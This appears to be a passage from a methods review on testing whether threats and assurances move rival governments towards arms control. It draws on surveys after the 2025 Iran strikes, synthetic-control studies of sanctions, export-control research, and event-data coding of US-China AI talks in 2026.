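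A Chinese record of restraint towards Vietnam made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. It made them more confident that China would leave the United States alone after a concession, without making China's threat less believable. Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance of being left alone less so. The first effect was about twice as large, so on balance respondents became readier to concede. Cebul and colleagues point out that this balance might reverse for a country whose threats people already believe, since more power would then add little to the threat's credibility while still weakening the assurance.

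Pauly's case studies rely on judging whether leaders expected to be punished even if they complied, while this experiment measures respondents' beliefs about that directly. But every respondent read a threat, so the experiment cannot show whether threatening was better than making the request without a threat. The concession was also one-sided and at Japan's expense, whereas arms limits with inspections would require Americans to give something up themselves and let them demand the same from China.

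### Iranian opinion after the 2025 strikes

Two organisations surveyed Iranians in September 2025, three months after the strikes. Neither ran an experiment, and their results are hard to reconcile.

Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, interviewed a random sample of about 1,000 Iranians by telephone and saw signs of a rally around the flag. Nine in ten called the missile attacks on Israel successful, nearly two-thirds viewed President Masoud Pezeshkian favourably, and for the first time a slim majority wanted Iran to develop nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. Only one in five wanted to accept European demands to stop UN sanctions from returning.

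The same people were open to some agreements. Majorities would consider temporary limits like those of 2015, and seven in ten liked the idea of a regional consortium whose members would renounce nuclear weapons and verify each other's activities. Half said Iran should not resume talks until it was confident that the United States wanted a mutually beneficial deal, and another three in ten wanted credible assurances against a new attack. These answers seem to support Pauly's argument, but people who say they would negotiate if they felt safe may find another objection once they feel safe. Only an experiment that gives some respondents that assurance would help show whether they do.

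The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, surveyed 30,372 people for *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), using an online questionnaire that it distributed through a service for evading internet censorship. According to The Week's *Who won the Israel-Iran war?* (2025), a third of respondents considered the war "national and patriotic", 52 per cent disagreed, and 58 per cent rated Ayatollah Khamenei's performance negatively. Most favoured direct talks with Washington, according to Iran International's *Survey finds Iranians believe Israel won June war, support US talks* (2025).

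Iranians who are telephoned at home by a stranger and asked about the government are likely to express more loyalty than they feel. People who use censorship-evading software and volunteer for a survey are likely to be more hostile to the government than their neighbours. GAMAAN weights its answers to match the population, but weighting by age or education does not correct for political differences among people of the same age and education. After weighting, the 31,450 responses to its June 2026 survey provided about as much information as a random sample of 6,200.

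*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki 2026) reports that 59 per cent of respondents in that later survey opposed building nuclear weapons. The difference between this result and the slim majority for a bomb in the telephone survey could reflect the change of method, a change of opinion, or both, since a second war and a violent crackdown on protests took place between the two surveys.

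One of its results is more useful because it compares people within the same survey. About 68 per cent thought the June 2026 agreement with the United States did not serve the Iranian people. Opposition was highest, at 81 per cent, among those who wanted to end the Islamic Republic. It was 62 per cent among the republic's firmest supporters and 48 per cent among reformists, who want gradual change within the system. Opponents of the regime may have thought the agreement would help it survive, while loyalists may have seen it as surrender. So a threat that weakened support for the government would not necessarily make the public want a deal, and a researcher who measured only approval of the leadership would miss this.

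### Fear, leaders and imagined threats

A quarter of GAMAAN's respondents in 2026 preferred not to say whether they had joined the January protests, even though the survey was anonymous. Random assignment partly protects an experiment from bias caused by such caution. If fear makes everyone overstate their loyalty by 10 points, the difference between the groups stays the same. But if reading about a foreign threat also makes people more anxious to sound patriotic, researchers could mistake that caution for a real rise in support for the government.

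A *list experiment* offers a partial remedy. Half the respondents see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "Iran should let inspectors into the bombed sites". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Frye and three colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015 and found support for Putin within about ten points of the level found by direct questions. Gallagher and colleagues also measured trust in the Iranian authorities both ways, and slightly more people expressed trust when asked directly.

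List experiments are less precise than direct questions. With 1,000 respondents and typical variation in the counts, a list experiment has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. To measure whether a threat changes the hidden opinion, researchers must split the sample again, into four groups of 250, which increases the margin to about 25 points. Few surveys are large enough to measure such a change precisely.

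Most of the threats in these experiments are also invented, and respondents don't expect to lose a job or a relative because of them. *Public Opinion and China's Strategic Communication* is more realistic because it tests the British public's responses to actual threats and persuasive messages from Chinese state media on a live policy issue. But respondents in an experiment see even real messages only once and in isolation, whereas a government facing a real threat spends months telling its citizens what to think of it.

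Leaders may reason differently from the public. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that experienced policymakers tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. They expect assurances to matter at least as much to policymakers as to the public, and found similar results in a subset of respondents who resembled policymakers. In a 2022 article, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences. Still, even well-educated citizens lack a leader's access to intelligence reports and do not risk losing office over the decision.

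Samples of officials would help, but they are small. With 100 former officials in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 14 percentage points. Unlike questionnaires, wargames require teams to respond to each other over several rounds. A team that rejects inspections in the first round may accept them in the third, or may start hiding its facilities. But the players on a team influence one another, so 30 games with eight players each provide 30 independent observations rather than 240.

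An agreement also needs support in the country making the threats. *Equals or Outcasts?* reports an experiment with 1,303 Americans in which existing sanctions did not make people meaningfully less willing to restore normal relations with the sanctioned country. The researchers had expected reconciliation to look weak. *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) is the registered plan for an experiment on how much Americans would pay for tariffs, sanctions and export controls against China and Canada. It has no results yet, and it is not designed to measure public reactions in the targeted countries.

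### An experiment on threats to AI projects

An experiment on AI could survey Americans and Chinese at the same time, with each group reading about the other country. Everyone would first read that both countries are close to building AI that can design its own successors, and that their diplomats are discussing a cap on AI training under which inspectors from each country would check data centres in the other. Each respondent would then read one of four randomly assigned accounts of the rival's conduct.

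| | No assurance | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | The rival says nothing about sabotage | The rival promises in writing not to interfere with any project that stays within the cap, and has kept a similar promise to another country for five years |
| Threat | The rival says it will sabotage the respondent's national AI projects unless the country accepts the cap | The rival makes the same threat and the same promise, with the same record |

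The main question would be whether respondents support the cap if inspectors can enter data centres in both countries. Further questions should cover support for admitting inspectors into their own country, for hiding data centres, and for their own government.

The main comparison is between people who read both the threat and the assurance and people who read only the assurance. Suppose support for the cap is 50 per cent with neither, 40 per cent with the threat alone, 60 per cent with the assurance alone and 58 per cent with both. A researcher who left out the assurance-only group would see support rise from 50 to 58 per cent and conclude that a threat works when an assurance comes with it. The full design shows that the assurance produced the entire increase and that adding the threat lowered support slightly, from 60 to 58 per cent.

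To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the main comparison, the study would need about 400 people in each group. Testing whether the assurance softens the threat takes more, because the researcher has to compare two differences:

(support with both − support with assurance alone) − (support with threat alone − support with neither)

In the example, this is −2 − (−10), or 8 points. Detecting even a 10-point effect of this kind would take about 800 people per group, or 3,200 in each country. Telling half the respondents that their own government favours the cap and the other half that it opposes it would help separate a rally from reactance, but would require an even larger sample. The study would be harder to run in China, where a survey company might refuse to ask about foreign inspectors.

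## Synthetic controls and other quasi-experiments

Researchers can randomly choose who reads about a threat, but not which governments receive one. A *quasi-experiment* is a comparison that imitates random assignment. It may use the timing of an event, a threshold that puts similar cases on different sides of a rule, or similar cases that the event did not affect. Economists have used such comparisons to estimate the effects of sanctions on Iran's economy and of export controls on technology companies, but applying them to arms control is harder.

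Designs based on thresholds are the least promising. Suppose a law imposed sanctions on any state that enriched uranium beyond 20 per cent. Comparing states just above the line with states just below it would show the effect of the sanctions only if each state's side of the line were close to random. But governments choose how far to enrich. A state that stopped at 19 per cent to avoid the sanctions would be a success for the threat, yet it would count as unaffected in the comparison.

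### How synthetic control works

Alberto Abadie, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed synthetic control with several colleagues. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of unaffected countries, built to stand for what the affected country would have been without the event. As Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls*, the researcher first chooses comparison countries that resemble the affected one, leaving out any that had a similar event or a large shock of their own. A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce the affected country's past. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one. The researcher keeps the same weights after the event and reads the effect as the gap that opens:

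effect in year t = Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ)

Here Y₁ₜ is the outcome in the affected country, Y₂ₜ to Yₙₜ are the outcomes in the comparison countries, and w₂ to wₙ are their weights.

For example, suppose a country spends $130 per head on its armed forces before a threat, while two unaffected countries spend $100 and $200. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on those two countries produce a synthetic country that also spends $130. If the two countries later spend $110 and $220, the synthetic country spends $143. If the real one spends $120, the estimated effect of the threat is −$23 per head. A real study has to match spending in many years, which is much harder to do by luck than matching a single year.

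Abadie's main example is the effect of reunification in 1990 on incomes in West Germany. The synthetic West Germany was a weighted average of Austria (42 per cent), the United States (22 per cent), Japan (16 per cent), Switzerland (11 per cent) and the Netherlands (9 per cent). Its output per head averaged $15,802 in the 1980s, compared with $15,809 in the real West Germany and $13,669 in a simple average of 16 industrialised countries. As a check, Abadie and his colleagues repeated the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1980. Output per head in the real and synthetic countries stayed close for another decade and diverged only around 1990, as it should if the method works.

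Researchers use *placebo tests* to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. They pretend that the event happened in each comparison country in turn and build a synthetic version of that country. For every country, including the affected one, they divide the size of the gap after the event by its size before, so that a country whose synthetic version matched it poorly from the start doesn't look strongly affected. The p-value is the share of all these countries whose ratio is at least as large as the affected country's.

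With 19 comparison countries there are 20 ratios, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05, however large the event's effect. With 12 it is 1 in 13, or about 0.08, which is too high to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Adding countries to lower this minimum may do more harm than good. Abadie warns that unsuitable countries bias the estimate and that a larger pool makes an accidental match more likely.

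### What sanctions did to Iran

Gharehgozli (2017) was the first to apply the method to sanctions on Iran, in *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran*. She estimated that sanctions between 2011 and 2014 reduced the country's output by more than 17 per cent, with the largest fall in 2012.

The effect on military spending was harder to predict. A state under sanctions may spend more because it fears an attack, or less because it is poorer. Farzanegan (2019), in *The Effects of International Sanctions on Military Spending of Iran*, built a synthetic Iran that was 53 per cent Angola, 30 per cent Nigeria, 12 per cent Algeria and 5 per cent Saudi Arabia. Its military spending closely matched Iran's until 2011. From 2013 to 2015, the real Iran spent an average of $119 less per head each year than the synthetic one, or 54 per cent of its 2012 level. Farzanegan and Batmanghelidj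 (2023), in *Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran*, put the total shortfall at roughly $9 billion a year.

Iran had the largest ratio of the 13 countries in the placebo test, at about nine, but the runner-up had a ratio of seven. The synthetic Iran also matched the real one well on military spending but was only about half as rich per head. But the estimate held up when Farzanegan removed Angola from the comparison and then Ecuador, which had taken over the largest weight. The study is reasonable evidence that sanctions cut Iran's military budget, though the exact amount is doubtful.

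Farzanegan and Dizaji found that multilateral sanctions significantly reduced Iran's military spending, but unilateral US sanctions did not. Neither study shows that Iran became less hostile or more willing to accept arms control, since a government can want a bigger army but be unable to pay for it.

Later studies estimate larger losses over longer periods. Zamani's *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?* puts the cost at about $1.2 trillion between 2011 and 2022, or an average of 23 per cent of Iran's economic capacity. Farzanegan and Nader Habibi estimate that the middle class was on average about 17 percentage points smaller than it would have been without sanctions, according to the University of Marburg's *New Publication on VoxDev* (2025). An earlier version of their research estimated about 11 points. Placebo tests do not measure this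 uncertainty, which comes from the researcher's choice of countries, years and definitions.

Spruk (2026), in *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes*, dates the event to 2006–07 instead of 2012. He argues that Iran chose confrontation with the West then and that the later sanctions were one consequence. He finds large and lasting losses in output, foreign investment and trade. If he is right about the date, studies that treat the years up to 2011 as normal include some of the damage in their baseline.

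Spruk's synthetic Iran closely matches the real one on output before 2007, but not on military spending. In 2006, Iran spent 3.32 per cent of its output on the military and the synthetic Iran 2.15 per cent. The event cannot have caused this gap, which existed before it. His definition of the event is an even bigger problem for a study of arms control, because it includes Iran's rejection of compromise proposals and its reduced cooperation with inspectors, both of which such a study would be trying to explain.

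### Measuring sanctions by degree

Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, used daily coverage in six American and British newspapers to build an index of how intense the sanctions were, and estimated how Iran's currency, prices and output moved with it. They did not use synthetic control because, they point out, Iran has had no clear periods with and without sanctions since 1979, and it is unclear which countries would make a suitable comparison.

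They conclude that without sanctions Iran's economy could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year instead of 3. Over 30 years, that would have made it between a third and nearly four-fifths larger. But about 83 per cent of the variation in growth remained unexplained. The index also cannot separate the direct effect of sanctions from the effect of the corruption and waste they encouraged. Farzanegan and Batmanghelidj think synthetic control handles this better, if the comparison countries were about as badly governed as Iran beforehand. They also note that the index leaves out Iranian newspapers, which probably have more influence in Iran.

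An index that rises and falls suits threats better than a single date, because threats strengthen and fade. In a study of negotiations, however, the index could introduce reverse causation. Newspapers write about sanctions when diplomats are discussing how to lift them, so coverage may rise because talks are under way.

### American export controls

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period:

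effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

This assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. An *event study* helps check this by estimating the gap between the groups in each period. If the gap was already widening before the event, the trends were not parallel. In finance, the term means measuring how far a share price departs from its expected path in the days around an announcement.

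American export controls suit these methods because they apply to particular Chinese firms from known dates. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied the American companies that had supplied those firms. The suppliers stopped selling to them, as Washington intended, but struggled to find other customers at home or in friendly countries. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value.

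An earlier version of the paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reports that American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. Untargeted Chinese firms may therefore be a poor comparison group. If sales to targeted firms fell by 30 per cent and cautious suppliers also cut sales to the others by 10 per cent, difference-in-differences would put the effect at only 20 percentage points.

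*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, studies the limits the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. The limits reduced the chance that American firms would export the targeted goods there. Oil prices collapsed the same year, which would have reduced Russian demand for imports anyway. Comparing controlled goods with other goods sold to Russia would remove much of that problem, because a weak economy should reduce demand for both.

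Newer research looks at Chinese firms. Some studies track their innovation after a 2007 American rule restricted exports with military uses. Others examine firms on the US Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Washington tends to list firms in strategic industries, and these firms may already have been growing unusually fast or receiving unusual state support. Listed firms may also rely on stockpiled parts for a while, so a study that ends after a year could miss most of the harm.

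Economists also disagree about which outcome matters. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Washington think tank CSIS, a critic of Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, accepts that the controls reduced American companies' sales but argues that the right measure is whether those companies keep their position against foreign competitors. Neither measure shows whether the controls made China more willing to negotiate limits on AI. Washington imposed the controls to protect its technological lead, so they are a poor test of a threat that the target could escape by accepting limits.

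### Finding a measure of willingness to negotiate

Governments and international agencies publish annual figures for output and military spending, but no such series exists for willingness to negotiate. Abadie suggests using leading indicators when an effect takes a long time to appear, and a nuclear dispute has several.

| Substitute | What it might show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requested inspections that the target allows | Whether it will accept checks | It depends on what the inspectors ask to see |
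| Level of uranium enrichment | Whether the target is holding back its programme | A government may enrich more to get a better price for stopping |
| Number of meetings | Whether talks are open | It misses secret meetings and counts stalling as progress |
| Share prices in the target country | Whether investors expect relief from sanctions | It mixes the chance of a deal with its expected value |

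In 2012, Iran was adding centrifuges while its officials met Americans secretly in Oman. A researcher relying on enrichment figures would have thought a deal was becoming less likely, and a count of public meetings would have excluded the Oman talks. Share prices may have been a better measure because investors had money at stake, and economists have studied how Tehran's stock market reacted to news of the nuclear negotiations. But a share price can rise because investors think a deal is more likely or because they expect a more generous one, and it will not reflect a secret meeting unless the news leaks.

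Combining these measures into one index would not solve the problem. If a threatened government attends four more meetings a year but lets inspectors into a third fewer sites, whether the threat appears to have helped arms control depends on how the researcher weights meetings against access.

Even with a perfect measure, a synthetic control needs comparison countries whose weighted average can reproduce the target's past. That average cannot fall outside the range of the countries in it. If every comparison country grants at least 90 per cent of inspection requests, no set of weights can match a target that grants 60 per cent. Most countries enrich no uranium, so no weighted average of them can reproduce Iran's enrichment record.

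Placebo tests are also hard to interpret here, because it is unclear what it would mean to threaten the enrichment programme of a country that has none. Abadie raises the same difficulty in the German example, asking "France would reunify with whom?"

### Where threats break the assumptions

Synthetic control assumes that an event has no effect before its recorded date, but targets often see threats coming. A firm that expects export controls may stockpile chips, and a government that expects an ultimatum may hide its equipment. Spruk cites a 2019 study by Sylvanus Afesorgbor showing that threatened and imposed sanctions can have sharply different effects, which suggests that expectations matter. Abadie suggests moving the date back to before anyone could have reacted.

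That works for a sudden threat but not for a standing one. A study of the American nonproliferation laws today, for example, would have no recent period without the threat and no unthreatened countries for comparison.

The method also assumes that the event does not affect the comparison countries. Laudati and Pesaran report that Turkey helped Iran to keep trading under sanctions, yet Turkey makes up 67 per cent of the synthetic Iran that Spruk uses for trade. If sanctions diverted business to Turkey, its trade would rise and make Iran's losses look larger than they were. Threats and attacks can also affect other countries. Libya became more secretive after the Osirak raid, so it would be a poor comparison country for Iraq.

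States also often face several coercive measures at once. In 2012 Iran faced new sanctions on its oil and banks while Israel was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. A synthetic control can estimate only their combined effect. If the sanctions pushed Iran towards talks and the threat of bombing made it warier of inspectors, the two effects could cancel out, and the estimate would be close to zero even though both measures had changed Iran's behaviour.

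Unrelated events can also distort the estimates. Bourse & Bazaar's *Who are the main losers when sanctions are imposed* lists the roughly 60 per cent fall in oil prices that began in 2014 as a possible confounder. Farzanegan's comparison countries mostly exported oil, so the fall hurt them too. Spruk's synthetic Iran for total output consists of Indonesia, Jordan, Vietnam and Turkey, none of which relied on oil exports as heavily as Iran did. The price fall may therefore explain part of the loss he attributes to confrontation.

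A great power may have no suitable comparison country. China's economy is larger than any other except that of the United States, so a weighted average of smaller economies cannot match it. Abadie notes that researchers can sometimes compare growth rates instead of levels. That might work for output, but no group of smaller countries is likely to match the development of China's most advanced AI projects. Only the United States has an AI industry on a similar scale, and it is also the most likely source of a threat against those projects.

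### Comparing sites within one country

One way around the shortage of countries is to compare sites within the threatened one. A researcher could divide nuclear sites into those worth bombing and those that an attacker would probably leave alone, then compare inspectors' access to each group before and after a threat. Suppose inspectors could make 90 per cent of the visits they requested to both groups beforehand. Afterwards the figure falls to 40 per cent at the sites worth bombing and 70 per cent at the others. Difference-in-differences gives

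(40 − 90) − (70 − 90) = −30 percentage points

Subtracting the 20-point fall at the other sites removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new president or a general quarrel with the inspectors. The comparison would directly test Coe and Vaynman's idea that states close sites because inspections could help an attacker. It may understate the total harm, because the fall at the other sites could also be a reaction to the threat.

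Iran's selective admission of inspectors since the 2025 strikes is consistent with fear of attack, but a state hiding forbidden work might close the same sites. To separate these explanations, the researcher would need a second group of disputes in which suspicion of cheating rose sharply but nobody threatened to attack. If access to sensitive sites fell just as far in those disputes, fear of attack would not be needed to explain the loss of access in the threatened cases.

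## Event data and text analysis of signals between AI rivals

Inspection visits and share prices are indirect signs of whether a government will negotiate. Researchers can also study what rival governments do and say to each other in public. *Event data* are short records, drawn from news reports, of who did what to whom and when. A report that China threatened the United States with countermeasures becomes a date, a source (China), a target (the United States) and a category (threaten). With enough records, a researcher can check whether talks or more threats tend to follow a threat.

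### Turning news into numbers

Many event datasets use CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme with 20 main categories ranging from public statements to mass violence. A newer scheme, PLOVER, has 16 categories and records the subject of an event, such as economics or military affairs, separately from the action.

To add events together, a researcher needs a numerical score for each. In 1992 the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published a scale based on ratings by a panel of international relations scholars. It runs from −10 for a military attack to +8.3 for giving military aid. In a version adapted to CAMEO, imposing an embargo or sanctions scores −8.0, threatening a non-military penalty −5.8, and signing a formal agreement +8.0.

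The scale measures how friendly or hostile a type of action is, but not how important it is. An agreement about missiles would score the same as one about giant pandas, which are mentioned in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September. Adding scores can also hide events, because an agreement and an embargo in the same week cancel out. Keeping separate totals for cooperation and conflict avoids this.

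Three automated datasets were designed to cover the whole world. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began as a US military research project, ended in April 2023, so it has no data on 2026. Its successor, POLECAT, uses PLOVER's categories and was designed for weekly releases. GDELT, the largest of the three, was designed to add records every 15 minutes. Anyone using GDELT or POLECAT should first check the files for gaps in the period of interest, because automated feeds can lose newspapers or stop altogether.

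Large datasets can be inaccurate. In 2016, Wei Wang and three colleagues reported in *Science* that only about a fifth of the GDELT protest records they checked described an actual protest.

### Do rivals return what they receive?

The usual statistical tool for such series is *vector autoregression*, which predicts each government's behaviour from the recent behaviour of all of them. For two governments and one month of memory, the equation for the United States is

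U(t) = a + bU(t−1) + cC(t−1) + e(t)

U is the score of American actions towards China, C is the score of Chinese actions towards the United States, t is the month and e is whatever the model fails to predict. China has an equation of the same form. The coefficient b measures inertia, the tendency to carry on as before, and c measures the response to the other side. A positive c means the United States answers hostility with hostility, which counts against the idea that threats work, while a negative c means it answers with cooperation, as it would if threats worked.

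Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.3 for both governments, and China makes a single gesture worth 4 points. American behaviour is 1.2 points better than before in each of the next two months. In the second month, this is partly because the first month's improvement persists and partly because China is still behaving better than it was before the gesture.

Goldstein and John Freeman used this method in their 1990 book *Three-Way Street* to study four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They found a lot of inertia but also reciprocity, meaning the governments tended to return cooperation and hostility in kind. They argued that a sustained series of conciliatory moves was more likely to change a rival's behaviour than a single gesture.

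Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse (1997) found reciprocity between the two sides in the Bosnian war. But they also found that Serb forces treated the Bosnian government better after outside powers turned hostile to the Serbs, which looks like successful coercion. A 2001 study of the Middle East by Goldstein, Pevehouse and two colleagues again found that reciprocity was common.

Reciprocity does not show that one government's action caused the other's, because confounders and reverse causation can affect these series too. Researchers also need a time unit short enough to show who moved first. If China answers an American measure within two days, monthly data will usually put both in the same month. A friendlier score does not necessarily mean an arms control agreement, since two governments can exchange many polite visits without signing one.

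### Measuring what officials say

Event data reduce a statement to one category. Text analysis can measure more detail, such as how specific a threat is or whether it comes with an offer to talk.

The simplest method is a *dictionary*, a list of words with a score for each. It takes little work to apply and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context. Three statements by China's Commerce Ministry in 2026 show the problem. On 4 June, the ministry accused Washington of "seriously damaging" Chinese companies' interests with chip controls and urged it to stop, but threatened nothing (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). On 5 August, it defended countermeasures China had just taken in a different dispute, including tighter controls on drone exports, and promised more if the United States added restrictions (Global Times, *China's countermeasures against US generally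 restrained*, 2026). On 17 November, it said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way, and asked for a return to consultation.

A dictionary of negative words would match many words in all three. A dictionary containing "countermeasures" would separate June from the other two, but would not distinguish August, when China had already acted, from November, when it had not.

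To train a *supervised classifier*, people label several thousand sentences as threats, criticism, offers and so on, and the program learns which wording goes with which label. Researchers can also give a *large language model* a written codebook and ask it to label each sentence. The model can follow an instruction such as "count a threat only if the action has not yet happened", but its training data may include how a past dispute ended, which could influence its labels. Removing names and dates reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

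All three methods need checking against human coding. At least two coders should independently label the same random sample of sentences, and the researcher should then test the program on sentences not used to build it. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when threats are rare. If 50 of 1,000 sentences are threats and a program flags 60 sentences, 40 of them correctly, it classifies 97 per cent of the 1,000 correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be 95 per cent accurate. More useful measures are *precision*, the share of flagged sentences that are threats (67 per cent here), and *recall*, the share of threats that the program flags (80 per cent).

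Another common measure, Cohen's *kappa*, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 89.6 per cent, so kappa is about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers should also report kappa for the human coders, because a program cannot be expected to reproduce distinctions on which people disagree.

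Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid online workers at labelling tweets and news articles. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result may not carry over to a Chinese ministry's statements, whose set phrases are very different from the language of tweets about content moderation.

Several projects have studied Chinese official texts. Michal Mochtak and Richard Turcsanyi (2021) assembled Chinese Foreign Ministry press conferences from 2002 onwards into a searchable collection. Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong trained a program to guess which articles in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had run on the front page. When the program suddenly gets worse at guessing, the party's priorities have probably changed. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing have used the newspaper and ministry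 records to score China's relations with other powers by hand, from −9 to +9. An unfriendly act lowers the Tsinghua score more when relations are good than when they are already bad. None of these projects measures how accurately a program can recognise a Chinese threat, and good results on front pages or general tone would not establish that accuracy.

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller traced the warnings China issued before it used force in several crises. They found that the wording tended to escalate through recognisable steps. A classifier could be trained to detect these steps, but phrases used before border wars may mean something different in a dispute over chips.

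### The autumn of 2026, coded by hand

A short example shows how many decisions go into such a series. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start AI safety talks. The two governments then held a first exchange during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The example starts a few days later, on 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit, and ends on 21 November.

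| Date | Event | US towards China | China towards US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | The leaders agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | +4.0 (intends to cooperate) | +4.0 (intends to cooperate) |
| 16 November | The United States restricts remote access to advanced chips | −8.0 (imposes embargo or sanctions) | |
| 17 November | China threatens countermeasures | | −5.8 (threatens) |
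| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | +1.9 (makes a visit) | +2.8 (hosts a visit) |
| 20 November | A US official reports an understanding on military AI | +3.4 (expresses accord) | +3.4 (expresses accord) |

The September agreement scores as an intention because the two sides announced plans but did not sign a treaty. Coding it as a signed agreement would double its score. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and experts quoted by VOA said the two governments still had to decide which incidents would require a call.

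The chip rule requires American licences for advanced chips going to data centres worldwide that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The nearest CAMEO category is an embargo, but the fit is imperfect. The rule also repealed some older controls, including one on files containing a trained AI model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

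Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry was more specific and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The table includes only the stronger statement because each government gets one score per issue per day.

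The last row is based on a television interview in which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Researchers next have to decide whether the chip rule and China's threat belong in a series on AI. Both concern the hardware AI runs on, but the Commerce Department issued the rule as an export control, and China's Commerce Ministry responded to it.

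| | US towards China | China towards US |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 16–22 November, chip measures counted as AI events | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| Same week, chip measures counted as trade events | +5.3 | +6.2 |
| Whole period, chip measures counted as AI events | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| Whole period, chip measures counted as trade events | +9.3 | +10.2 |

In the week of the summit, American behaviour towards China on AI counted as hostile under one rule and friendly under the other, though neither rule is wrong. Researchers testing whether pressure affects AI talks should record the chip measures as pressure and the talks as the outcome, in two separate series. Combining them into a single score could cancel out the effect they are looking for.

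### Errors in the record

Even the dates are uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, a Sunday. Morrison Foerster dates the filing to 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. If weeks start on Monday, using 15 November puts the rule in the week before the meeting. Using 19 November puts it after China's threat, which Jornal do Comércio's *China ameaça retaliar se EUA restringirem acesso remoto a chips de IA* (2026) dates to 18 November, so the United States seems to have defied a warning. That report also calls the rule a proposal. A coder who relied on it would record an attempt at deterrence, but China was demanding that Washington reverse a measure it had already issued, which is compellence.

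Duplicate reports are easier to spot but can still distort the totals. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026), a Reuters story on Bessent's interview, appeared on 20 November, and AsiaOne published it a day later. A program that merges only reports with the same date would count the understanding twice, raising the American total for the whole period, with chip measures included, from +1.3 to +4.7. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the understanding again on 28 November.

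Officials also repeat themselves. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November, Bessent announces the launch of a dialogue that the leaders had agreed on in September. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, he was confirming preparations for the next round, due on 27 November. It also mentions several rounds of contact between the two teams, in person and online, to settle the agenda. None of these contacts has its own entry, so the series looks empty from late September to mid-November. Military officials also met on 2–3 and 18–20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

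The two governments also described the same meetings differently. In September the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On China's list, it was the AI Dialogue and would take place in November.

The difference over military AI is more serious. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. If a stricter rule credited China with the understanding only when Beijing confirmed it, China's score for the week, with chip measures included, would fall from +0.4 to −3.0. The stricter rule is safer for a study of agreements,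 because an official describing his own side's success has reason to make a vague exchange sound firmer than it was.

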